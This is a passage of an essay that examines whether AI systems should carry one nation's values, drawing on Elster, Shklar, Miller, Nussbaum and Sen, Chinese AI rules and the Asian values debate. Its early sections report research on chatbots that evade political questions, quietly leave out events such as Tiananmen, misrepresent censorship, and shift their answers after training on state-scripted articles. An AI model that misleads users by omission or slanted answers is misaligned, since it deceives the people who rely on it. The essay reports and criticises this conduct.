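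Sincerity is the hardest of these to check, because people easily come to believe what suits them. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, Elster (2005) quotes Tocqueville's remark that political parties act without conviction less often than people suppose, because they have a gift for forming brief convictions that fit their interests at the time. An official who wants to sell his country's AI abroad may sincerely come to believe that it suits everybody.

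### A published target and a missing event

China's chatbots show how an AI can have published values and still fail to be truthful. Anyone can read the twelve values and the rule that makes companies uphold them. Suppose a student in Chengdu asks one of these chatbots what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it describes only the square's monuments and the crowds that gathered there that spring. Every sentence would be true, but she would not learn that the government sent troops against the protesters.

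Pan and Xu found that real models left out facts about the Great Firewall in this way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* separates "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades the question. Refusal is more honest, since the user at least learns that there is something to look up elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, an audit of DeepSeek, concludes that quiet rewording may work better than refusal and be harder to detect.

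A model may also mislead people about the censorship itself. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) used 31 facts about eight topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, and compared the probability a model assigned to each true sentence with the probabilities it assigned to several false ones. A model with eight billion parameters rated the statement that the government had used military force against civilians at Tiananmen far above the false versions. It failed on the statement that censors remove references to the massacre in mainland China, for which one of the false alternatives was that Chinese schools discuss the events openly. These are only two of the 31 facts, and a sentence's probability is not the same as an answer to a user. Still, they suggest that a model can have learned about an event and be unreliable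 on whether anyone hides it.

The chatbot's published rules forbid content that harms the national image, and a defender could call that fair warning. The student could guess from the rules that some history is missing, but she would have to know about the killings already to guess that they were left out.

### The argument for declaring partial values

The case for declared partiality goes roughly like this:

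1. Every target is partial, because particular people choose the values and control the system.
2. If those people declare whose values they chose, users can discount the AI's answers and contest its values.
3. If they call the target universal, users can do neither, because they don't know that there is anything to discount or contest.
4. So it is more honest to declare partial values than to claim to serve all humanity.

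The opening premise is close to true of where an AI's values come from and who controls it, since some group has to write the rules and hold the off switch. It is less convincing about who benefits, because a system that forecasts floods can help a village in any country, whoever built it.

Even if no target is neutral, some can be more partial than others. Every football referee probably has a favourite team, but one who tries to ignore his preference is less partial than one who has promised the home side a penalty. Researchers have to measure how far AI models differ. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, both Chinese and American models refused political requests about China more often than those about other countries, but the gap was much wider for the Chinese models.

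There is not yet enough evidence for a general ranking. Lim and Röttger write in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) that researchers have only a limited understanding of how political bias varies between models from different countries. The direction of a bias can also depend on the question. In tests for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), models were more likely to support governments that permit criticism than governments that restrict it, but they were also more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive ones. Showing that all models are equally partial would require deciding how to weigh such findings against each other.

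The premise about discounting is more promising, and a simple calculation shows what is right about it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a state-built dam near her village has safety problems, and she initially thinks the dam is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Suppose also that an impartial model would say "no known problems" for 90% of sound dams and 20% of unsound ones. If it gives her that answer, the chance that the dam is sound rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If a model that protects the state's image would say "no known problems" for 95% of dams of either kind, the same answer from that model should leave her estimate at 50%.

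If nobody has told a chatbot's user that its answers about a dam are slanted, she will trust the dam too much. A clear declaration prevents this mistake, but she still needs another source to find out whether the dam is sound. She also needs a more detailed declaration than governments usually give. "Core socialist values" doesn't tell her that the slant covers dams, and she might also distrust the chatbot's accurate advice about vaccines.

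Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers who traced Chinese state media into the training data of American models, told the New York Times that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message" (Pierson and Wang, *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*). He thinks people would react differently if they knew an answer came from the People's Daily, some more favorably and others less. So a label would help both groups decide how much weight to give an answer.

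Declaring an AI's values openly does not by itself allow people to contest them. A government can publish its values and still punish people who argue with them, and foreigners usually have no say.

Calling a model universal doesn't always prevent scrutiny. Researchers have compared supposedly general models across languages and countries, though ordinary users may well be less suspicious of a model with that label. A developer can also state a universal aim and still disclose who chose the model's values, for example by writing that it wants to help everybody and that forty employees in San Francisco wrote the rules.

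A developer whose model favors one nation is more honest if it says so than if it claims the model serves all humanity. But saying so doesn't make it more honest than a developer who tries to treat everyone fairly and reports where the attempt fails.

### What a false universal claim is good for

Schmitt suspected that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Even if he was right, the cheating may do some good, as Elster's essay explains. Elster studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. He assumed for the sake of argument that the delegates cared only about their own interests, and asked why they would then argue from principle.

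He found several reasons. Opponents concede more to a speaker who seems principled, because they don't expect him to compromise. Talk of the public interest hides private deals and can win over delegates with no stake in the matter. Other members may punish a speaker who openly appeals to his own advantage. An impartial argument also lets the losing side give way without humiliation.

But people are suspicious of a principle that fits the speaker's interest too neatly. If rich delegates propose a tax cut for the rich alone and claim that everyone will eventually gain from it, few will believe them. They do better to propose a smaller cut that includes some poorer people, who then benefit from the delegates' hypocrisy. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" and thinks it makes decisions fairer on average, though he admits that this is speculative. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy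 and Constituent Debates* applies the same idea to the Italian case.

One of Elster's own examples shows the danger of presenting a partial aim as an impartial one. In the 1920s Yale University wanted fewer Jewish students but, after a scandal at Harvard, did not want open quotas. It adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York. The disguise made the policy slightly less effective, because a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee might now have a better chance. But it also made the discrimination much harder to prove, and harder to attack than an open quota would have been.

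Elster's account of the Philadelphia convention suggests the opposite. It met in secret, and the delegates of the slave states hardly tried to argue that slavery was right. They threatened to leave the Union instead, and the threat worked. Their candor about what they wanted did not help the people they enslaved, and Elster thinks that in public they might have had to be more careful.

The political theorist Judith Shklar defended hypocrisy on other grounds in *Ordinary Vices* (1984). She ranked cruelty as the worst vice and hypocrisy well below it, and called hypocrisy "one of the few vices that bolsters liberal democracy". According to Times Higher Education's summary of her view, hypocrisy lets people wear masks and play roles, so a liberal democracy should be wary of public measures to abolish it. A clerk who dislikes immigrants but serves them politely is a hypocrite, but the immigrants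 are better off than if he showed his dislike.

Shklar also worried about people who make a career of exposing hypocrites. *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (Nyhan, 2005) quotes a passage in which she connects the charge of hypocrisy with societies in moral confusion and ideological conflict. People who can't agree about what is right can still catch an opponent breaking his own rules, which is easier than showing that the rules are wrong. Her example of where this can lead, according to Gambino (2018), is Nietzsche. He was brilliant at unmasking moral hypocrisy, but she thought he came to hate mankind, and that this hatred made him despise liberal democracy too.

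Her ranking of the vices won't persuade everyone. *Resisting the avalanche*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, explains that the ranking and her liberal view of politics support each other. An official who puts national unity above avoiding cruelty could accept neither.

For AI, the most useful part of this defence is accountability. Suppose a company promises that its medical assistant treats all patients alike, and a Kenyan doctor shows that it recommends worse treatment for patients with African names. She can quote the promise, and the company has to correct the assistant, justify the difference or admit that the promise was false. If the company had announced that it puts its own nationals first, it could answer that it never promised equal treatment.

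If the company openly refuses the standard, the doctor can still appeal to the law or to ordinary morality, but she has to argue for equal treatment without help from the company's own words. A declared national target also gives some people a standard. A Chinese citizen can quote "integrity" and "rule of law" to an official who has lied to her. A foreigner has a weaker claim under values that the party-state wrote for its own citizens.

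### Where critics can speak

All of this depends on critics who can find the difference between a company's promise and its conduct, publish it and make the company face consequences. Elster's own conditions support this reply. He argues that pretending to be impartial only benefits people if some others in the system really are impartial, although nobody needs to know who they are. Someone also has to be willing to punish those who break the norm, and the norm is stronger when debates are public. He suspects that a few sincere people may sometimes be enough to make many others behave better.

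In Beijing, a citizen who thinks that a chatbot has violated "freedom" may find no newspaper willing to print her complaint. The chatbot may not help her write it either, given how often Chinese models refuse requests to criticize the government. Under these conditions, those who falsely claim to serve all humanity gain a good reputation and risk little. An open declaration of partiality would probably be better there, because it would at least warn outsiders.

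The reply is weaker against claims a government makes abroad. A minister in Nairobi or a journalist in Jakarta can quote the Chinese government's promises back to it, and the government wants something from them. It also speaks about humanity most often to foreign audiences.

### China's universal language

China's government declares particular values for AI at home and universal ones abroad. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on countries to align AI with "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". Justice, democracy and freedom are also among the twelve core socialist values that the government applies at home, and equity is close to equality, another of the twelve. Neither list specifies who decides what democracy means. Patriotism is only on the domestic list, because people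 in different countries have different loyalties.

The language has since become more ambitious. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". On 17 July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai, "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He added that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different countries' cultures.

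Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries access to China's AI system for weather warnings. This fits Elster's account, in which a speaker who claims to serve everyone must give others something in order to be believed. The offers are also consistent with an ordinary contest for influence, so they are weak evidence about whether Xi was sincere.

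Five weeks later Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, went further in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, saying that AI should not mirror a single region's civilization or "the culture of one country only". In the same speech he cited the Interim Measures as proof that China takes AI safety seriously, but did not mention that these rules require chatbots to uphold core socialist values.

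The two positions are compatible if universal principles apply between states and each state chooses the values for AI within its own borders. The 2023 initiative supports this reading because it asks companies to obey other countries' laws when they sell AI there. Such a rule would be impartial between governments but not between people, since a citizen who disagreed with her government could not appeal to humanity's values against it.

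Taiwan is a hard case for this view. Developers there are building a language model from Taiwanese government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. Chinese officials could answer that Taiwan is not another country, but then Beijing would be deciding which cultures its own principle protects.

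China's plans for training data are harder to reconcile with the language it uses. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Pierson and Wang report that the plan covers more than two dozen fields, including scientific research and manufacturing, and also calls for sharing the datasets worldwide. According to Fudan University, officials released another plan at the Shanghai conference, with eight initiatives on matters such as data, computing capacity and rules.

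Some of the motives for giving AI openly national values are easy to sympathize with. In findings published in 2023, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported that ChatGPT had called the basketball player Yao Ming the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States. Training on more and better Chinese text would help prevent such errors. But the researchers also complained that ChatGPT "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions about China". More accurate data would not resolve that complaint, because the researchers were objecting to ChatGPT's candor.

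The largest dataset China has released is WanJuan, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory designed to match "mainstream Chinese values". It covers subjects from medicine to current events, and Pierson and Wang note that it is also available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Much of it may be harmless, and they cite no measurement of how it changes a model. In the Llama 2 experiment, however, a few thousand articles scripted by the Chinese government were enough to shift a model's answers. Offering a dataset with one country's values in five foreign languages is hard to reconcile with Sun's remark.

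A declaration of values may also fail to reach the people it affects. Suppose a company in Bangkok uses the Thai version of WanJuan to train a history tutor for schools, without telling the schools that it did so. The laboratory passes the test of publication because it has declared its values, but the pupils learn from a tutor whose values nobody has declared to them.

American officials have done something similar by promoting open models "founded on American values" as a possible world standard. A government that thinks its values are good has a reason to want others to adopt them, and it gains influence if they do. A government that openly favors its own values in AI may therefore soon promote them abroad, and outsiders should judge its declaration partly by what it exports.

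### What a full declaration would contain

An honest declaration would have to say what the values are, who wrote them, what they leave out, how they are tested and how they can be changed. The table shows what a ministry in an invented country might write about its public assistant.

| Part | What the ministry might write |
|---|---|
| Values | The assistant follows the constitution. On family matters it ranks duty to parents above a career. |
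| Authors | Eleven officials and four professors wrote the rules. Nobody from the opposition took part. A foreign company made the original model. |
| Omissions | The assistant does not discuss the prison riot of 1998 or criticize serving judges. It says so whenever a question touches on either. |
| Tests | A foreign university asked 3,000 questions. The assistant left out an important fact in 7% of its answers about the government and in 2% of the rest. |
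| Change | The minister may change the rules at 30 days' notice and has done so twice. Users abroad have no vote. |

A foreigner might dislike almost everything in this declaration and still find it useful, because she would know when to look elsewhere and could check the claims. To show that the declaration is also accurate, the ministry would have to let outsiders run their own tests. It couldn't publish every test question in advance, because developers would then train the assistant to answer those questions and little else, but it could publish old questions after replacing them.

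China's government has endorsed part of this standard. In its 2023 initiative, it asks developers to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but its domestic rules let providers keep their test questions and blocked keywords secret. A critic abroad could fairly ask it to bring those rules in line with the initiative.

Omissions are the hardest part of an AI's partiality to declare. If a government lists a prison riot among the forbidden subjects, every reader learns that there was a riot. The government could instead name a broader category, such as "unrest in state institutions", and have the assistant say that it is withholding something, but even that would lead some users to search elsewhere. If the government wants people to forget the riot, it can't declare everything the assistant omits.

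## What could justify giving an AI one nation's values?

A government can describe its AI's values completely and truthfully without having had any right to choose them. One defence of that right appeals to national self-determination, the idea that a people may run its own affairs. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The members of a nation share values.
2. People who share values may live by them.
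3. The nation's state speaks for them.
4. AI affects how people live, so the AI they use at home should reflect the values they live by.

If all four are true, a state may require AI within its borders to follow the nation's values. A democrat can make this argument as easily as an autocrat. Gardels quotes Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French AI company Mistral, who complained that American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" although French and American values differ in "subtle but important ways".

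### Do the members of a nation share values?

*Whence differences in value priorities* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined how far people's values depend on their country. It used three surveys that measured values in different ways. The first covered nearly 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second about 42,000 people in 19 European countries, and the third almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. A result that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one questionnaire's wording.

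The intraclass correlation, a standard statistic, estimates how much of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between countries rather than differences among people in the same country. Suppose four people in each of two countries rate the importance of obedience from 1 to 7. In one country they answer 2, 4, 4 and 6, and in the other 3, 5, 5 and 7. The averages are 4 and 5, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 2 within each country and 2.25 among all eight people. The difference between the countries adds only 0.25, or about 11% of the total. In 5 of the 16 possible pairs of one person from each country, the person from the country with the lower average gives the higher rating.

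If the answers were instead 2, 3, 3 and 4 in one country and 5, 6, 6 and 7 in the other, about 82% of the variation would lie between the countries. Knowing someone's nationality would then be a good guide to her view of obedience. (Researchers also correct the figure for small samples, which this example ignores.)

For most values, real countries seem closer to the first pair. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People in nearly all countries gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships. Only conformity values, such as obedience and politeness, showed a pattern that might reflect a culture's shared outlook. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out the explanations that people in different countries merely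 use rating scales differently or compare themselves with different groups.

These findings weaken the premise. An AI that followed a national average would misjudge many citizens' values. Where citizens agree on something, foreigners often agree too, so that agreement is not a reason to build a separate national AI.

A defender can reply that people who rank abstract values alike may still disagree about what those values require. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, give the example of fairness, which may mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. Suppose farmers in two villages put fairness near the top of their list, but one village divides its water equally and the other gives more to the older families. An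 assistant drawing up a village's watering schedule has to follow one custom or the other, and a survey of abstract values would not show which. This is a good reply, although such customs also vary between regions, classes and faiths within a nation.

Other defenders could give up the premise altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* recounts an 1882 lecture in which the French thinker Ernest Renan argued that a nation needs only shared memories and a present wish to keep living together, not a common race, language or religion. On this view, two Chileans can disagree about abortion, God and taxes and still belong to one nation. But then the nation has no finished set of values to give an engineer. Its members would have to decide on one, and the argument would depend even more on whether the state decides for them fairly.

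### May a people live by its own values?

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer recalled television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once what they wanted and supported them, though he did not share their history. Walzer calls the morality he shared with the marchers "thin". It condemns arbitrary arrests and lies by officials, and people from very different cultures can recognize it. A "thick" morality is the detailed set of duties and virtues that a particular community has built up over time. When the marchers later had to decide how to pay for hospitals, they would draw on their own thick morality, and Walzer saw no reason for them to copy foreigners or for foreigners to copy them.

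This suggests that an AI could apply some values everywhere and adapt others to local custom. It could refuse to help torture a prisoner in any country, but vary its advice about who should care for an elderly father. The boundary between the two kinds of values is hard to find. Leibo and colleagues argue that developers who try to write down neutral, thin principles inevitably bring in assumptions from their own thick morality. For example, an American developer might think that a rule about respecting each adult's independent choice is thin, then find that many families elsewhere consider it foreign.

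The British philosopher David Miller (1993) makes a more specific case for nations in *In Defence of Nationality*. He holds that national identity is a proper part of personal identity, creates limited obligations to fellow nationals, and justifies claims to political self-determination. He admits that national identities are partly mythical, but values them because they maintain solidarity in large societies where most people are strangers. He denies that this requires a state to suppress its minority cultures.

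The right Miller defends has limits. Saylor Academy's *Comments on National Self-Determination* quotes him as writing that national communities have a "good claim" to decide matters that "concern primarily their own community". A tutor for a country's own schools plausibly fits this description, but the Chinese dataset WanJuan does not, because it has versions in five foreign languages. Miller also allows in *On Nationality* that a nation can determine its own affairs without full sovereignty, so the Welsh or the Catalans could have a claim over the AI in their schools without having a state.

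One argument for letting a people decide for itself, found in the philosophical literature on nationalism, is that outsiders tend to misunderstand what a group wants, even if they mean well. A team in California might spend months on a model's advice about Kenyan funerals and still get it wrong. Another argument, which applies even if foreigners could decide just as well, is that people who take part in governing their nation gain a kind of control over their own lives. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects that a voter who loses does not govern herself, because the majority governs her.

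The literature also describes a state that is formally independent but relies so heavily on a neighbour that the neighbour in effect decides its policies. A country could end up in this position if its courts, schools and hospitals all used one foreign model whose owner could change its answers overnight. This is a good reason for a nation to want control over its AI, even if it does not object to the values the foreign owner has chosen so far.

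Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, rejects the special standing that Miller gives to nations. She regards nationality as an accident of birth and "a morally irrelevant characteristic". Her main example comes from Rabindranath Tagore's novel *The Home and the World*, in which the landlord Nikhil is willing to serve India but reserves his worship for "Right which is far greater than my country". Nussbaum fears that someone who calls himself an Indian first has no principled objection to a neighbour who is a Hindu first, or an upper-caste landlord first. She also asks why values that give Americans reason to unite across race and class should lose their force at the border, so that a woman from China counts as a fellow while she lives in Boston but not after she moves home.

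If a people may live by certain values because they are its own, a province or a religious minority can make the same claim against the national government. A state that wants national values in its AI but refuses regional ones would have to explain why the national border matters morally and the provincial border doesn't.

Nussbaum thinks people can keep their local attachments. She borrows a picture from the Stoics, who imagined each person at the centre of a series of circles: family, neighbours, city, country and finally humanity. People may give the inner circles special care if they can justify it in universal terms. Parents look after their own children first, for instance, because children in general do better that way. By the same reasoning, an AI that knows one district's clinics and dialect well may be good for everyone, if other districts have their own AIs.

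She would object to an AI that taught pupils to see their country's ways as natural. She writes that many Americans assume a normal family has a father who earns and a mother who keeps house, and that they would learn from places where grandparents, villages or women's associations raise children. A tutor with purely national values would deprive pupils of that comparison.

Boston Review's *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans* treats cosmopolitanism as a matter of moral principle and patriotism as a matter of identity. On this view, a woman can feel thoroughly Danish and still believe that Danes matter no more than anyone else. This removes some of the disagreement between Miller and Nussbaum, though they would still differ on whether shared nationality by itself creates duties.

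### Local values without a single truth

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, defend local values for AI without relying on nations. They think much work on alignment assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that with enough time, information and freedom from bias, reasonable people would agree on one correct set of values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues drop the assumption of convergence and ask how people who keep disagreeing can live together.

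Their answer borrows an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing a large quilt out of many patches. Laws, conventions and habits of compromise hold the patches together even where people's values don't match. For AI they recommend four things:

- giving systems more information about the setting they work in
- letting communities shape the norms of the AI they use, within the limits of the wider society
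- updating systems continually as norms change
- dividing decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators

They also argue that a single AI for every setting has to be bland, however capable it is, because its designers must choose behaviour that suits the least forgiving audience. The maker of a general model could keep basic safety limits and let others adapt the rest of its behaviour.

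Leibo and colleagues cite coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the assumption they reject, which is only partly fair. Yudkowsky did not count on complete agreement, since his superintelligence would leave options open where people's corrected wishes diverged. But he did give those corrected wishes authority over what people actually want, and Leibo and colleagues do disagree with him about that.

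Fischer and Schwartz's results can be reconciled with persistent disagreement if people mostly agree on abstract priorities and disagree about customs and particular cases. Leibo and colleagues also need to show only that it would be unwise to design AI on the assumption that values will converge, not that they never will.

The quilt described by Leibo and colleagues supports national AI less than it first appears to. Their communities include trade unions and religious groups, and they want many centres of authority. A state that centrally set the values of every chatbot would impose uniformity on its own citizens, much as Leibo and colleagues fear a global developer would. They also concede that people sometimes only act as if they agree with a society's rules, because of coercion or habit. Such a society may be stable, but dissenters may reasonably think stability is not enough.

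### Does the state speak for the nation?

In the Asian values debate of the 1990s, Asian governments and their critics argued about who speaks for a people. Ministers and other representatives of Asian states met in Bangkok in 1993 to prepare for the United Nations' World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. In their *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), they reaffirmed the Universal Declaration and agreed that all human rights are universal. But they also wanted others to bear in mind "the significance of national and regional particularities", objected to interference in their internal affairs, and claimed that every country has the right to determine its own political system.

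The Declaration granted less to peoples than to countries. It restricted the right of self-determination to peoples under colonial, alien or foreign rule, and included a provision that nobody should use the right to undermine a state's territorial integrity. A government could therefore cite the Declaration against foreign critics, but a minority within its borders could hardly cite it against the government. A state that claims a right to its own AI on grounds of self-determination, but forbids a minority to build one, would repeat this pattern.

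Some governments went further at the Vienna conference and around that time. *Human Rights and Asian Values* (Sen, 1997) quotes Singapore's foreign minister, who warned against using universalism "to deny or mask the reality of diversity". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, the best-known champion of Asian values, also defended authoritarian government because he believed it helped economies grow.

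Many Asians disagreed. Rights groups held their own meetings in Bangkok alongside the ministers because they feared that governments would insist on an Asian version of human rights, according to *Overview* by HURIGHTS OSAKA, a human rights information centre in Japan. *Human rights*, an article in the left-wing Australian newspaper Green Left, reports that these groups accused their governments of avoiding their obligations. The groups wrote that international support for human rights in Asia "cannot be considered to be an encroachment" on sovereignty. Five years later, the Asian Human Rights Charter called theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism, according to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998).

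The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the most thorough reply. He pointed out that about 60 percent of the world's people live in Asia and share no set of values that distinguishes them from everyone else. Even one country can be hard to summarize. An almanac he owned counted 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among Japan's 124 million people, because many Japanese practise both.

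Sen then showed that Asian traditions contain arguments for freedom as well as for order. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had stone inscriptions carved urging people to respect one another's sects. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Moghul emperor Akbar decreed that anyone might change religion. Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values often cite, advised a follower on how to serve a prince: "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." Sen did not claim that Confucius was a democrat. He also noted that classic Western writers, such as Plato and Augustine, championed order and discipline.

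In the Analects, a governor praises a man who denounced his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that this is integrity. Suppose a young man asks a chatbot with "Confucian values" whether he should report his father for tax fraud. A government that wants obedient citizens and a scholar who takes this story seriously would train the chatbot to give opposite answers, and both could cite Confucius. The tradition alone doesn't determine which answer is the national one, so whoever selects the training examples has to decide.

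Sen's central point was that the rights in dispute belonged to Asians, and that Western guilt could not cancel them. His reply implies that the governments ignored their own dissenters by presenting a disagreement among Asians as one between Asia and the West.

Sen held that a person has a right against torture simply as a human being, whatever her government or compatriots want. His argument therefore doesn't depend on rights groups being elected or representing a majority. On some other questions, such as which festivals a school assistant should mention, it would be fair to object that nobody elected these groups.

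Sen also answered the economic argument for authoritarian rule. Studies available in 1997 did not clearly show that political rights slow growth, and Africa's fastest-growing country, Botswana, was a democracy. He added that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because voters and journalists press governments to act. Between 23 and 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961. A state that wants to speak for its people has to hear from them first, so a chatbot that refuses to help write criticism serves that aim poorly.

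A state can speak for its nation without holding Western-style elections. The philosopher John Rawls described "decent hierarchical peoples", whose rulers follow a widely shared doctrine, often a religious one. These rulers need ways to learn what the people believe, such as letting dissenters speak without fear. An elected government may also fail to speak for its nation, for example if a religious majority votes for severe discrimination against a minority. So a state's claim to choose an AI's values depends on whether citizens can object to those values publicly and get an answer. A government that punishes critics may happen to hold values most citizens share, but neither it nor anyone else can easily find out whether it does.

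Schmitt's suspicion of people who claim to speak for humanity applies equally to people who claim to speak for a nation, because neither humanity nor a nation can itself retrain a model.

### What should an AI take from its country?

Suppose a state does speak for its people reasonably well. Its AI could reflect the country in several ways, and the self-determination argument supports some of them much better than others.

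This justification works best for manners. Leibo and colleagues observe that people in some cultures take bluntness for honesty, while people in others expect indirectness and care to save face. An assistant that helps an employee turn down her manager's request should probably write a different letter in Osaka than in Amsterdam. Survey evidence also supports this, because conformity values seem to be the ones people within a country are most likely to share. A mistake also does little harm, since the employee can ask for a blunter version. But developers and users can make these adjustments themselves, without a law.

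Local law is almost as easy to justify. A widow who asks about her husband's house needs her own country's inheritance rules, and advice based on another country's would harm her. But explaining a law is different from enforcing it. Self-determination doesn't justify obeying a statute that orders chatbots to report anyone who insults a minister, because citizens who can't safely criticize the minister can't be said to have accepted the statute.

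The argument is harder to apply to history. A nation may reasonably want its children to learn more about its own past than about other countries', and every textbook leaves things out. Some nationalists would allow more. Renan thought that forgetting and even historical error were essential to making a nation. But people who are supposed to determine their own future need to know what their state has done. The student in Chengdu whose chatbot left out the killings of 1989 can't judge whether she wants a state with such powers. The argument therefore supports choosing which events to emphasize, but it counts against hiding events that citizens need to know about to judge their government.

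The argument from self-determination gives the least support to making an AI loyal to a government. It holds that a state gets its authority from its people, who must be able to say whether it still represents them. If the state uses AI to make it hard to express disloyal opinions, then cites the resulting agreement as proof of its authority, it assumes what it has to prove. A state may still forbid an AI to help plan a violent coup, but most governments would do that whatever their national values.

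When Gardels asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort Chinese models, Lee answered that different cultural zones will censor different things. He did not distinguish between taboos that belong to a people's way of life and bans that protect its rulers. Gardels adds examples: criticism of the Party in China, speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy against Muhammad in the Islamic world. Unlike a ban on criticizing the Party, which protects the people who imposed it, a taboo on blasphemy is plausibly part of a people's way of life. Many believers would want it even if no official enforced it, although others in the same country might not.

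Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that citizens should be able to get an AI that fits their values, not that the state may forbid them to use others. A Muslim in Paris or an atheist in Jakarta may want an assistant that differs from the national one, and Miller's condition about minority cultures supports letting them have it.

### When may an AI favor its own people?

An AI can follow one nation's values without treating foreigners as less important, as the imagined assistant did when it helped both nurses equally. Moral partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own people because they are one's own, needs a separate defence.

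In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan starts from a view he thinks most people hold, that an impartial core of morality requires everyone to respect the worth of others and that relationships add special reasons. Nearly everyone approves of parents who favor their children and condemns people who favor their own race, and McMahan places favoring one's nation somewhere between the two. He takes seriously only "universalist" nationalism, which grants people of all nations the right to favor their own. He dismisses the claim that only one nation has this right and the rest must submit to it.

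Defenders compare the nation to the family partly because both greatly benefit people. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested that Canadians gain about as much from the rule of law and public health care as from their families. Critics answer that receiving such benefits is different from having a relationship that is valuable in itself, since a foreigner living under Canadian law would gain much the same things.

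People who accept national partiality usually defend it only under certain conditions, such as that other people have protectors of their own. If every child has a parent, each parent can favor their own child and no child goes without care. But if a child is orphaned, the neighbours' duties change. Similarly, a government's AI could justifiably search for scholarships for its own citizens if other students had similar help. Refugees without a state, or people whose government can't afford capable AI, would have a stronger claim on its help.

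Everyone also has to respect basic rights. *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller, 2005) defends favoring compatriots but balances this against human rights and a duty to treat other peoples fairly. A mother may buy her daughter a bicycle but not steal one from the child next door. Likewise, a national AI might negotiate hard for its country's exporters, but it could not break into a foreign hospital's computers to help them.

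Philosophers disagree about how much partiality this leaves room for. A health ministry might ask its AI to distribute a scarce vaccine during a pandemic. A cosmopolitan rule would send the first doses to the people in greatest danger, wherever they live. A rule that favors compatriots would first vaccinate all nationals at serious risk, then send doses to countries that have none. Under either rule, a healthy young citizen would wait while people abroad were in danger.

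The remaining condition is that whoever is partial has limited power. A father may cheer for his son in a school race, but the other parents will object if he is also the judge. Similarly, national partiality is easier to accept when no nation can decide the outcome for all the others. Leibo and colleagues expect the wish for power in any diverse society, and worry more about one group or coalition gaining so much power that no one else can resist. A superintelligence under one nation's control could give that nation this much power. A government that defends its national AI on these grounds therefore has a reason to want other nations to have capable AI too.

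## Does declaring partial values push rivals to race or help them to bargain?

If one superintelligence could determine how everyone lives, every government would care who builds it first. A government that declares national values for its AI gives rivals some idea of what they would live under if they lost. They might find that prospect intolerable and speed up their own development. Or they might conclude that the other government mainly wants to run its own country, and offer it a deal.

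### A target that leaves little to fight over

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the problem with coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One of his aims was to give people alive today no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. If the AI will serve everyone's corrected wishes no matter who switches it on, a country gains little by switching it on itself.

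People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answered that careless programmers of any faith would fail technically. They would get a solar system covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an instead of an Islamic world, and a careless university laboratory would get something just as worthless. The builders' loyalties matter only if they are competent enough to build what they intend.

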